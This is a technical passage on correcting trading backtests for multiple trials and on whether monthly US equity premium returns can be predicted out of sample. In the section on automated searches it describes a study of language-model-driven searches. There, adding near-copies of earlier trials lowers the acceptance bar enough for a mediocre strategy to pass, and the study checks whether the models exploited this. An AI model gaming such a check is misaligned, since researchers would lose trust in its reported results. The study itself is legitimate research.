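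The best rule up to 1986 bought when the Dow was above its five-day average and sold short when it was below. From 1987 to 1996 it earned 2.8% a year, with a p-value of 0.322. That p-value implies a standard error of about six percentage points, so the result is compatible with a modest real gain but hard to reconcile with the earlier 18.7%. Sullivan and colleagues also simulated a trader who each day followed whichever rule had earned the most so far. This trader made 14.9% a year over the full century and 2.8% a year in the last decade, but lost 5.5% a year on the futures.

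Trading conditions could account for much of the early profit. The five-day rule made 63 trades a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have erased its gains. It also traded at the same closing prices that produced its signals. When the researchers delayed every trade by a day, the best return over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8% a year. The lower return was still significant, but the best Sharpe ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.34, with a corrected p-value of 0.26.

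Correcting for the number of trials does not fix a weak baseline. For returns, the baseline was to stay out of the market and earn nothing, so a rule could beat it simply by owning shares while they rose. The best rule of 1987–1996 made only six trades in ten years and earned 14.4% a year, while the Dow gained about 13% a year before dividends.

Adding rules can raise or lower the p-value. In the data for 1915 to 1938, it rose from 0.01 to 0.097 as the researchers worked through the first 500 rules without improving on the best one found early on, then fell below 0.002 when they tested a better rule. The correction covers only rules similar to those in the set, so a neural network that nobody included would need a new test.

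### Limiting the damage from poor models

A researcher can accidentally inflate the Reality Check's p-value by including a poor, erratic model. Suppose model A has an average gain over the baseline of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, so its t-statistic is 2 and its one-sided p-value is 0.023. The researcher also tried an unrelated model B, with an average gain of −0.10 and a standard error of 0.05. In the artificial data, the Reality Check treats B as equal to the baseline, so B's average exceeds 0.02 by chance 34% of the time. This raises the p-value for the best model to 0.36, even though B's actual results made it an implausible candidate for best model.

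Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, makes two changes. It divides each model's average gain by its standard error, so that models with erratic gains no longer dominate the maximum. With this change alone, the p-value in the example falls to 0.045. The test also stops treating clearly bad models as equal to the baseline. If a model's t-statistic is below $-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which is −1.97 for 1,000 days, its artificial averages stay centred on its real average. Model B's t-statistic is −2, so B is effectively excluded, and the p-value returns to 0.023.

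The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary in a finite sample, so Hansen's method also gives a lower and an upper p-value. The lower one assumes that all the losing models are as bad as they looked, and the upper one assumes that they are equal to the baseline. If the two are far apart, the result depends heavily on the poor models in the set. Neither version of the test corrects for failed attempts left out of the set.

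### The models that the data cannot separate

Both tests need a baseline, and their result concerns a single model. The method in *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2010) needs no baseline and produces a set of models that contains the best ones with a chosen probability, much as a confidence interval contains an unknown number.

The procedure starts by testing whether all the models have equal expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the researcher removes the worst performer and tests the rest again. The models that remain when a test first fails to reject form the set. Repeated testing usually makes false rejections more likely, but here the researcher can use the same 5% threshold at every step. This is because a good model is unlikely to be removed until all the inferior ones have gone, and the procedure continues past that point only if it makes a false rejection.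 This control of false rejections is guaranteed in large samples.

When the data contain too little information to distinguish the models, the confidence set is large, which Hansen and colleagues regard as a strength. The Diebold-Mariano test did not show a significant difference between Sitaula and Opitz's two averages of neural networks and the no-change forecast, so a confidence set built from these three forecasts would probably include them all. Being in the set is therefore poor evidence of skill, because a bad model with erratic errors can remain when the data are too noisy to exclude it.

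The set also depends on which models are compared. In Hansen and colleagues' study of US inflation forecasts, a no-change forecast based on the latest month's inflation was never in the set. In the later of two periods, a no-change forecast based on the past year's inflation had the lowest squared error of any model. Two earlier papers had disagreed about whether economic models could beat "no change" because they used these different baselines.

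### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The methods so far need a daily record for every model. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio, published in 2014, needs only the winner's returns, the number of trials $N$ and the variance $V$ of the trials' Sharpe ratios. The first step sets a bar,

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N),$$

where $K(N)$ is the average best score of $N$ independent worthless rules in standard errors, given by the formula in the previous section (2.53 for 100 rules). The second step calculates how far the winner's Sharpe ratio $\widehat{SR}$ stands above the bar:

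$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,\widehat{SR} + \frac{k-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of returns, $s$ their skewness and $k$ their kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with fat tails. Both Sharpe ratios must be per period, not per year. Researchers usually require a result of at least 0.95.

Suppose the best of 100 rules has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.8 over five years (1,260 days), with a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 8. The annual Sharpe ratios of the 100 trials have a standard deviation of 0.447, which is what worthless rules would produce over five years. The bar is 2.53 × 0.447 = 1.13 a year. Dividing by $\sqrt{252}$ gives daily values of 0.1134 for the winner and 0.0713 for the bar. The numerator is 0.0421 × 35.5 = 1.49, the denominator is 1.04, and the result is $\Phi(1.44)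 = 0.925$. The rule fails, though it would have scored above 0.999 with a bar of zero.

| Trials | Standard deviation of annual Sharpe ratios | Bar (annual Sharpe ratio) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.447 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.447 | 1.13 | 0.925 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.447 | 1.46 | 0.77 |

The spread of results across the rules matters as much as the number of rules tried. If some of the researcher's rules were truly bad, the spread would be wider and the threshold for the best result higher, even though bad rules don't make a lucky winner more likely.

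A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.925 does not mean a 92.5% chance that the rule works. The 0.95 threshold is much stricter than it looks, because the winning rule must beat the average lucky winner by 1.645 standard errors. The best of 100 independent worthless rules would pass only about 0.15% of the time. In the example, the best of 100 such rules has about a 0.3% chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1.8, so a Reality Check would probably accept this rule, even though it fails the 0.95 threshold.

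An experiment in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) shows the drawback of this strictness. It tested the kind of acceptance rule that automated research systems use. Each simulated search had 40 strategies, five of which were given a real advantage. In this version of the experiment, each strategy's return was a real market return plus its own noise. The rule adopted the strategy with the best training record among those that passed four checks, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and adopted nothing if none passed.

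| True t-statistic of the real signals | False picks if the researcher always adopts the best | Searches in which the rule adopts anything | False picks among the rule's adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 38.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 18.8% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 2.5 | 2.0% | 38.7% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 98.2% | 0% |

With 40 trials, the deflated Sharpe ratio requires a t-statistic of about 3.8, which is the expected best t-statistic among 40 worthless strategies (2.19) plus the one-sided 5% critical value (1.645). In searches that include five independent real signals, each with a true t-statistic of 2.5, at least one would pass 39% of the time, almost exactly what Zheng found. The best of 40 worthless strategies exceeds 3.0 only 5% of the time, and a test with that threshold would have detected a real signal in about 84% of the same searches.

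The rule does use real information. In a simpler simulation with weak signals, Zheng compared it with a coin toss that adopted the best strategy as often as the rule did. False strategies made up 20% of the coin toss's adoptions and none of the rule's. For the weakest signals in that simulation, however, the rule adopted a strategy in only 1.7% of searches, and 40% of those strategies were false.

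Zheng's most useful finding is that the deflated Sharpe ratio can miss real signals when it is calculated from total returns. In Zheng's test, it rejected every real signal, even at a t-statistic of 4. The market's daily standard deviation was about 2.1% and the strategies' own was 0.7%, so market noise hid the advantage. Using returns in excess of the market fixed this. Without planted signals, a researcher would have seen that the search found nothing, but not that the test had missed real signals.

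### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017) defines a measure of the selection process rather than of the winning rule. The researcher lines up the daily returns of all the trials and divides the history into an even number of blocks, such as 16. Half the blocks serve as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data. The researcher finds the best trial in-sample, ranks it among all the trials out-of-sample, and repeats this for every way of choosing half the blocks, which gives 12,870 splits for 16 blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the in-sample winner ranks below the out-of-sample median.

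Here is a small case with three rules, four blocks and returns in per cent, using total return in place of the Sharpe ratio.

| Rule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

Choosing on blocks 1 and 2 picks rule A, which comes last on blocks 3 and 4. Choosing on blocks 3 and 4 picks rule C, which comes last on blocks 1 and 2. The other four splits mix early and late blocks, and rule A comes first in both halves each time. The chosen rule therefore fails in two of the six splits, which gives a probability of backtest overfitting of 33%. But a forecaster could only have chosen on blocks 1 and 2 and traded in blocks 3 and 4, where rule A came last. Mixing early and late blocks makes a rule that has stopped working look more reliable than it is.

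If the trials are independent and worthless, the probability of backtest overfitting is 50% on average, but a single dataset can give a very different figure because the thousands of splits reuse the same few years. The measure only compares the trials with each other. If every rule lost money but one consistently lost the least, it would be near 0%. If the researcher had tried 100 slight variations of one excellent rule, their ranking would be mostly chance and the measure could be near 50%. A study therefore needs to report this probability alongside the winner's performance against a baseline.

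### When nobody knows the number of trials

The main objection to all these methods is that researchers rarely know how many models they tried, for the reasons given in the previous section, and readers know even less.

When the exact number of trials is unknown, a partial answer is to calculate the largest number with which the result would still pass. The rule in the worked example passes the 0.95 threshold only with up to about 55 trials, so a reader who thinks that several hundred were run can discount the result without an exact count. Because $K(N)$ grows slowly, a 20% error in the count hardly matters, but reporting 10 trials instead of 1,000 raises the example's score from 0.77 to 0.99.

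A log of trials is better than an estimate of their number, and the Reality Check makes such a log easy to share. To continue someone else's search, a researcher needs only the data, the baseline, the best gain so far, the 500 or so simulated maxima, and the random draws that produced them. The researcher then updates the best gain and the maxima with each new model. White pointed out that rival teams could keep a joint record this way without revealing their models. A log still omits ideas that a researcher rejected after looking at a chart.

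With preregistration, the correction only needs to count the tests that the researcher announced. Before looking at any results, the researcher fixes the data, models, scores and decision rules in a dated public document, as Upadhyay did for the futures study. Preregistration is weaker for historical data than for a medical trial, because the outcomes already exist.

If the researcher uses a hold-out set only once, to test the selected model, the result needs no correction for the number of models tried earlier. But the test has low power if the hold-out set is short.

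### Corrections inside automated searches

Software can record every trial, which removes much of the counting problem, but it can also respond to the correction. Gençay studied this in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, using searches run by language models. After each proposal, the system recalculated the bar $\sqrt{V}K(N)$ from the trials so far and accepted a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded it. Gençay fixed the settings and decision rules before the runs and recorded every step so that others could recompute each decision.

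All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it reported that nothing qualified. The one accepted strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in the later period, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The intervals for all the selected strategies, accepted or not, included zero. But the intervals were wide, typically about 0.9 on either side, and Gençay planted no real signals, so the study can't show how many good strategies the bar would reject. Gençay's earlier study had also used the later period for the American shares, 2022 to 2025, so those data were not fresh.

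This threshold is more lenient than the full deflated Sharpe ratio because it omits the margin of 1.645 standard errors. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies would exceed it about 44% of the time. The best strategies in Gençay's searches exceeded it far less often, probably because many of the strategies tried were near-copies of each other.

Adding near-copies of earlier trials can also lower the bar. A new trial whose Sharpe ratio equals the average of the earlier ones raises $K(N)$ slightly but reduces the spread by more. Adding 30 such trials to an existing 30 multiplies the spread by 0.70 and $K(N)$ by 1.13, so the bar falls by about a fifth. When Gençay added 30 such trials to recorded searches, the bar fell by a median of 0.18. A researcher could therefore get a mediocre strategy over the bar by adding such trials to the record.

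Setting a minimum value for the spread cut the bar's median fall to 0.05, and never letting the bar drop eliminated the fall. The language models did not clearly exploit the weakness. With only three searches in each group, 69% of their proposals were near-copies when they were shown a bar that could fall, compared with 65% when the bar was hidden.

### Tests that stay valid under continual searching

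An ordinary p-value assumes that the researcher tests once, at a time chosen in advance. An automated system violates this assumption because it checks its candidates every day and keeps adding new ones. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on an imaginary bet that remains valid in this setting.

Each new rule starts with a notional stake of 1, which measures the evidence for the rule. Every day the system multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda Y_t$, where $Y_t$ is the rule's return after costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a betting fraction fixed beforehand. (The test averages five such stakes with different fractions.) If the expected value of $Y_t$ is never positive, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The system can therefore check the stake every day without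 raising the error rate.

The system also has a lifetime error budget, say 5%, which it divides among the rules as they appear. With 24 rules and equal shares, each rule must reach 24/0.05 = 480 before the system accepts it. Only returns from after a rule's registration count, and any change to its settings makes it a new rule that needs its own share. The chance of ever accepting a worthless rule stays below 5%, even if the system uses old results to choose new rules.

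Benhamou and colleagues tried this on 24 calendar rules, such as holding shares around the turn of the month. They gave the real returns random signs, so that no rule could work, and simulated 3,000 histories. Repeatedly checking ordinary p-values led to at least one false acceptance in 94.5% of these histories, while the betting test led to none. In a separate simulation, an agent picked whichever random series had done best recently and tested it on later data. The false acceptance rate was 93.1% with ordinary tests, 18.4% when every series had the full 5% error budget, and 1.8% when the series shared it.

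The test takes a long time to accept a rule that works. When the simulated data contained a real gain of 14.4% a year before costs, the test accepted the rule in 70% of simulations, typically after 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. With a gain of 9.6%, it accepted the rule in only 8%, so within a career it would seldom accept gains of the size researchers usually hope for.

On actual returns from January 2015 to May 2026, none of the 24 rules passed. The largest stake reached 1.93, and passing required 480. Repeated ordinary testing would have accepted a rule based on January returns in early 2016, and that rule lost 0.9% a year over the whole period. Passing the betting test would not have ensured future profit either. The test's guarantee covers rules that never had a positive expected score, so a rule that worked for ten years and then stopped could still pass on its old record.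 Benhamou and colleagues suggest that each acceptance should expire and that every renewal should use a new share of the error budget.

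## Can monthly stock index returns be predicted out of sample?

Economists have tried to forecast the US stock market from dividends since at least 1920. They have proposed dozens of predictors, nearly all tested on the same history of returns, so the literature amounts to one large search with an unknown number of trials. By about 2000 most finance economists accepted, mainly on in-sample evidence, that the equity premium was predictable.

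Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, ran the best-known predictors through a single out-of-sample test and reported that none would have helped an investor beat the historical mean. The published version (Welch and Goyal, 2007) covers more variants and reports a few possible exceptions.

### One test for every predictor

Each predictor enters the same regression,

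$$r_t = a + b\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the equity premium, based on the S&P 500's log return with dividends, and $x_{t-1}$ is the predictor's value one period earlier. The 17 or so predictors include dividends, earnings and book value relative to share prices, interest rates and bond yields, inflation, and the amount of new shares that companies issue. Every year the researchers re-estimate $a$ and $b$ on all the data so far, forecast the next year, and compare the result with the average premium up to that date. The oldest series start in 1872, and forecasting starts 20 years after a series begins. Other runs start in 1965 or drop all data from before 1927.

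Welch and Goyal plot the running total

$$C_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big[(r_s - \bar r_s)^2 - (r_s - \hat r_s)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r_s$ is the historical mean and $\hat r_s$ the regression forecast. The line rises in years when the regression was closer and falls when the mean was closer. To see how a test starting in 1965 would have ended, a reader compares the line's last value with its value in 1965, so the researcher's choice of starting date matters much less.

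The plot also shows whether the gains come from a few unusual years. Suppose the mean forecast is 5%. In a crash year, the regression forecasts −2% and the actual premium is −10%, which adds 15² − 8² = 161 to the line. In an ordinary year, the regression forecasts 2% and the actual premium is 12%, which subtracts 10² − 7² = 51, so the gain from one such crash year is larger than the loss from three such ordinary years.

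The table shows annual results, with R-squared adjusted for the number of coefficients.

| Predictor | In-sample R-squared | Out-of-sample R-squared | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
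| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Shares as a proportion of all new securities | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |
| All variables in one regression | 13.8% | −139.0% | Not given |
| Each year's best combination so far | None | −22.5% | −43.4% |

The last five regressions with an in-sample figure were significant in-sample at the 10% level or close to it, but only the share of equity in new securities also beat the historical mean significantly out of sample. Its out-of-sample success came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 to 64 and then partly recovered. Many other predictors also did well in those years, but none did well in the next thirty. The regression on all variables had the best in-sample fit, but its squared error out of sample was 2.4 times that of the historical mean.

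One apparent success came from look-ahead. Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson proposed a predictor that measures how far consumption is from its usual relation to wealth and income. They estimated that relation on the full sample, which gave the predictor an out-of-sample R-squared of 16.8%. When Welch and Goyal estimated the relation using only the data available at each date, the R-squared fell to −4.3%.

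Critics objected that out-of-sample tests have low power. Welch and Goyal replied that if the relationship were stable and the test merely weak, forecasts would be poor early, when the coefficients rest on little data, and improve later. They found that forecasts were better early and worse later. They also simulated histories in which the book-to-market ratio had a stable effect. In 67% of the histories where the ratio was significant in-sample, it was also significant out of sample.

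### Restricting the regressions

Campbell and Thompson argued that no sensible investor would have followed the raw regressions. In the early 1930s shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but the estimated slope on the earnings-price ratio was negative, so the regression predicted that shares would do worse than bills. An investor who believed that cheap shares have higher returns would have ignored that estimate.

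Their remedy is to restrict the forecasts in two ways. If the estimated slope has the opposite sign to the one theory predicts, the forecaster uses the historical mean. If the forecast premium is negative, the forecaster sets it to zero. The table shows out-of-sample R-squared for monthly returns, with forecasts starting between 1927 and 1971 and ending in 2005.

| Predictor | Unrestricted | Both restrictions |
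|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65% | 0.08% |
| Earnings-price ratio, ten-year average earnings | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43% | 0.00% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.55% |
| Long minus short interest rate | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| Inflation | −0.22% | −0.17% |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36% | 0.27% |

Of the 12 predictors they tested, five beat the historical mean without restrictions and eight with both.

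Campbell and Thompson then used valuation ratios to forecast returns without estimating how past returns had moved with those ratios. In a steady state, the expected return on shares is the dividend yield plus dividend growth, and growth is the share of earnings that companies retain multiplied by their return on equity. With a dividend yield of 3%, half of earnings retained and a return on equity of 6%, the forecast is 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6%. All 11 versions they tried had a positive monthly R-squared, from 0.24% to 0.97%. The theory is certainly too simple, but it can still improve forecasts if it removes more estimation noise than the bias it adds.

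These gains also shrank over time. The best version, which uses the smoothed earnings-price ratio itself as the forecast, had an R-squared of 1.33% from 1927 to 1956, 0.51% from 1956 to 1980 and 0.01% from 1980 to 2005.

### What a tiny R-squared is worth

Campbell and Thompson also worked out how much an investor gains from a given R-squared. Let the excess return be

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

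where $\mu$ is the average premium, $x_t$ is a predictor with mean zero and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is unpredictable. The investor values a portfolio at its expected return minus $A/2$ times its variance, where $A$ measures risk aversion. An investor who cannot see $x_t$ always holds the same proportion in shares, $\mu/(A\sigma_r^2)$, and earns an average excess return of $S^2/A$, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio per period. An investor who sees $x_t$ holds $(\mu + x_t)/(A\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ and earns

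$$\frac{1}{A}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

When $R^2$ and $S^2$ are small, the proportional gain is therefore about

$$\frac{R^2}{S^2}.$$

From 1871 to 2005, the monthly Sharpe ratio of US shares was 0.108, so its square, $S^2$, was 1.2%. The smoothed earnings-price ratio had a restricted out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives 36%, the proportional increase in average excess return from using the forecast. For an investor with risk aversion $A = 3$, the increase is about 1.7 percentage points a year. In annual data, the same predictor has an R-squared of 7.9% and the squared Sharpe ratio is 11.8%, so the proportional increase is 67%.

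The investor earns part of this extra return by taking more risk, so under the same preferences the predictor is worth only half of it, or about 0.9% a year. Using the predictor also requires heavy trading. If monthly volatility is 5%, the proportion in shares averages about 72%, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points.

Campbell and Thompson measured the value of their forecasts while keeping the proportion invested in shares within realistic limits of 0% and 150%. For the forecast based on the smoothed earnings-price ratio without estimated coefficients, the gain was worth 1.89% a year from 1927 to 1956, −0.04% from 1956 to 1980 and 0.46% from 1980 to 2005, before trading costs.

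The formula also helps identify implausibly high R-squared values. A monthly R-squared of 5% would multiply an investor's average excess return by more than five, which is hard to reconcile with a market where many people are looking for such predictors.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

Welch and Goyal accepted that an investor can reasonably rule out negative forecasts and that small gains can matter. But they traced some of the measured gain to holding more shares rather than to forecasting. An investor who used the gap between long and short interest rates held the maximum 150% in shares in 59% of months, and a more cautious investor gained only about half as much. A predictor built from consumption, wealth and income was worth 0.06% a month if the data were available immediately but −0.12% with a one-month delay, and the government publishes the data one to two months late.

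Welch and Goyal also found that even with the restrictions, the most promising monthly predictors had a negative R-squared from 1976 to 2005, about −1% for the dividend-price ratio, the Treasury bill rate and the equity share of new securities. They took this as a sign that the relationships were unstable.

Campbell and Thompson (2008) argued in an earlier draft of their paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that a variable that genuinely predicts returns, with a stable coefficient, is quite likely to do poorly out of sample for a long time. A short calculation supports this. If a predictor has a true monthly R-squared of 0.5% and the forecaster knows its coefficients, its squared error will still be higher than the historical mean's over about 35% of ten-year periods and 25% of thirty-year periods. An out-of-sample R-squared of −1% over thirty years would be less likely,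 since it is nearly two standard errors below the true value. Several predictors failed together, but their failures are not independent evidence because they were all forecasting the same returns.

### Averaging the forecasts

If each regression is unreliable, a forecaster can average their forecasts. In 2010, David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou ran a separate regression for each of 15 economic variables and combined the forecasts. They reported that the combinations consistently beat the historical mean.

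For $N$ forecasts $f_i$ with average $\bar f$, the arithmetic is exact:

$$(r-\bar f)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r-f_i)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three regressions forecast returns of 1.5%, 0.5% and −0.8%, and the actual return is 1.0%. Their squared errors average 1.25 and their variance is 0.89, so the combined forecast of 0.4% has a squared error of 0.36. A combination can therefore beat the historical mean even when every regression in it is less accurate than the mean.

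Averaging also shrinks the forecasts toward the historical mean. If the 15 predictors are uncorrelated, the average forecast differs from that mean by one fifteenth as much as the forecast from a single regression on all 15. This helps explain why combining forecasts can be useful even though the same kind of data also produced the −139% in Welch and Goyal's table.

Equal weights seem to matter because they need no estimation. Welch and Goyal had blended each regression with the historical mean, using a weight estimated from past forecasts, and nearly all of the annual blends did worse than the mean alone. Switching each year to the combination of variables with the best record did even worse. The evidence for averaging is weaker than evidence from fresh data would be, because by 2010 researchers already knew how the individual predictors had done over the same decades.

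### Twenty-nine newer predictors

Researchers kept proposing predictors after 2008. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, although the samples included the years those papers had studied. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. That leaves a small number, at most nine or ten of the 29, that still performed reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample.

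An earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, lists results for each variable on data to 2020. These variables were significant both in-sample and out of sample.

| Predictor | Horizon | In-sample t-statistic | Slope in first and second half | Out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals (company profits not yet received in cash) | Year | 2.98 | 4.70, 7.16 | 16.7% |
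| Company cash flow | Year | −3.08 | −6.15, −4.58 | 5.2% |
| Growth in consumer spending | Year | −3.40 | −6.02, −4.48 | 4.9% |
| Investment relative to capital | Quarter | −3.42 | −2.17, −0.93 | 2.3% |
| Treasury bill rate | Month | −1.71 | −0.50, −0.26 | 0.14% |

Only the Treasury bill rate passes the tests for predicting monthly returns, and only at the 10% level. By the Campbell-Thompson formula, its R-squared of 0.14% would raise an investor's average excess return by about 12%, if the predictability were real and lasted. Short interest, the amount of stock that investors have borrowed and sold, had a higher monthly R-squared of 0.74%, but it was not significant in-sample and its slope changed sign between the two halves of the sample.

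The annual results look much stronger but are based on few observations. With 40 annual forecasts, an R-squared of 10% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Five of the 46 variables survived, more than the two or so expected to pass a 5% test by luck, but most of the tests used a looser threshold or overlapping data. Good results in the years after the papers appeared would be better evidence.

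### Twelve thousand predictors and twelve months

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued instead that forecasters had been using models that were too small. Their model's inputs are 14 of Welch and Goyal's predictors and the latest market return. It multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds them up, and takes the sine and cosine of the result. Repeating this with 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 *random Fourier features*, which can approximate almost any smooth nonlinear function of the inputs. A ridge regression then fits 12,000 coefficients to the latest 12 months of returns.

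A regression with 12,000 coefficients can fit 12 returns exactly in infinitely many ways, and ridge regression with a tiny penalty gives the solution with the smallest coefficients. The forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns, so the model has at most 12 adjustable weights, however many features it uses. Past months get more weight when their inputs resemble today's. With this many features, the similarity of two months is close to $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between their inputs.

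The strategy holds the market in proportion to the forecast. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou found that its Sharpe ratio rose as they added features, and that a standard momentum strategy, which buys after good months, did not explain its returns.

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main exchange that followed. Stefan Nagel showed that with a 12-month window the model is close to a simple rule that never learns how the predictors relate to returns. The rule averages the past 12 monthly returns, with weights falling from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by how much the predictors varied over those months. It makes large bets after good returns in calm periods.

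Kelly and Malamud replied in 2025 that Nagel's rule is not a fair benchmark, because Nagel derived it from the model after seeing the results and nobody was using it beforehand. They also argued that a rule based on the predictors' volatility describes the model better.

### The trailing average as a benchmark

Guo and colleagues avoid the objection by using a benchmark that long predates the model, a strategy that holds the market in proportion to its average return over the last 12 months. This trailing average is much noisier than the historical mean in Welch and Goyal's tests, which uses all past data. Guo and colleagues also add the intercept that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou left out of their regression. The t-statistics in the table test whether each strategy's average return exceeds what its exposure to the market explains, and then whether it exceeds what the market and the trailing-average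 strategy explain together.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1931–1974 | Sharpe ratio, 1975–2020 | t-statistic against the market, 1931–2020 | t-statistic after adding the trailing average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.46 | 0.56 | | |
| Trailing 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 2.70 | |
| 12,000 features, almost no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, penalty preferred in the original paper | 0.55 | 0.35 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
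| 12,000 features, penalty chosen on past data | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

The large model's apparent timing skill is significant against the market alone, but not once the trailing average is included. Since 1975, both strategies have had much lower Sharpe ratios than buy-and-hold.

The model forecast the return itself poorly. With almost no penalty, its out-of-sample R-squared was about −1% against the trailing 12-month average. If monthly returns are uncorrelated, that average has a squared error about 8% higher than the long-run mean's, so the model would score about −9% against the long-run mean, the usual baseline.

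Guo and colleagues then replaced the 12 months of predictors used for each forecast with a randomly chosen block from another period, leaving the returns unchanged. Over 100 repetitions, the t-statistic against the market averaged 2.88, slightly above the 2.82 with the correct dates. The Sharpe ratio was 0.43 in both cases. The strategy's returns therefore did not come from matching the predictors to the returns that followed them.

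### Why bigger models seemed better

Theory offers an explanation for the rising performance. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with each other and have no relation to returns. If $c$ is the number of features divided by the number of observations and $c$ is above 1, the unpenalised model's extra squared error is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c-1}.$$

This is ten times the variance of returns at $c = 1.1$, equal to the variance at $c = 2$, and 0.1% of it at $c = 1{,}000$, which corresponds to 12,000 features and 12 months. Accuracy improves steadily as the model grows, even though the features don't predict returns, because the smallest coefficients that fit the data shrink and the forecast approaches the average return. The best penalty in this situation is infinite, which leaves only the average. When Guo and colleagues used past data to choose the penalty, they selected the largest available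 value in 48% of months.

The missing intercept also matters because the inputs barely change over 12 months. Most features are therefore nearly constant, and a regression without an intercept can use them to reproduce the average return. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average while still leaving out the intercept, the Sharpe ratio at the preferred penalty fell from 0.46 to 0.12. That version is deliberately handicapped because it cannot represent an average return, but the drop shows that most of the performance came from reproducing that average.

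Kelly and Malamud defended leaving out the intercept because the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues point out that the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility. These scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Both figures are correct, but 0.7% is small only relative to the monthly volatility of 4% or 5%, and the regression has 12 observations to estimate everything else.

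### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that the 12-month model's forecasts follow recent returns, and Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had suggested that persistence in returns might explain the forecasts. They disagree on whether the model adds anything beyond recent returns. In the original specification without an intercept, the t-statistic after including the trailing average is 1.81 at the preferred penalty and 1.88 with almost no penalty, just short of the usual threshold. With a 120-month window and a low penalty, it is significant at the 5% level over the full sample. Guo and colleagues attribute this to choosing the penalty and the window with hindsight. When the penalty was chosen from past data, the t-statistic was 1.90, and about a quarter of simulations using predictors from the wrong dates produced a higher one.

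The more general claim, that larger models forecast better when researchers penalise them properly, does not depend on this one application. Its theory assumes that the predictors contain some real information, so a larger model can approximate the true relationship more closely, whereas Guo and colleagues' explanation assumes that they contain none. Their proofs also assume independent data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for slow-changing monthly predictors. They do not claim that the equity premium is constant or that machine learning cannot forecast it.

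A separate problem, raised in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026), is that the relationship between predictors and returns may change after the model has learned it. Coqueret and Laguerre repeated the 12,000-feature test over 15-year periods. The strategy's average monthly return was 4% over the full sample, 0.5% from 1975 to 1989 and 7% from 2005 to 2019. These figures depend on the size of the strategy's positions. Results also varied with the *bandwidth*, a setting that controls how sharply the features respond to the inputs. Larger bandwidths gave steadier results, but average returns fell towards zero.

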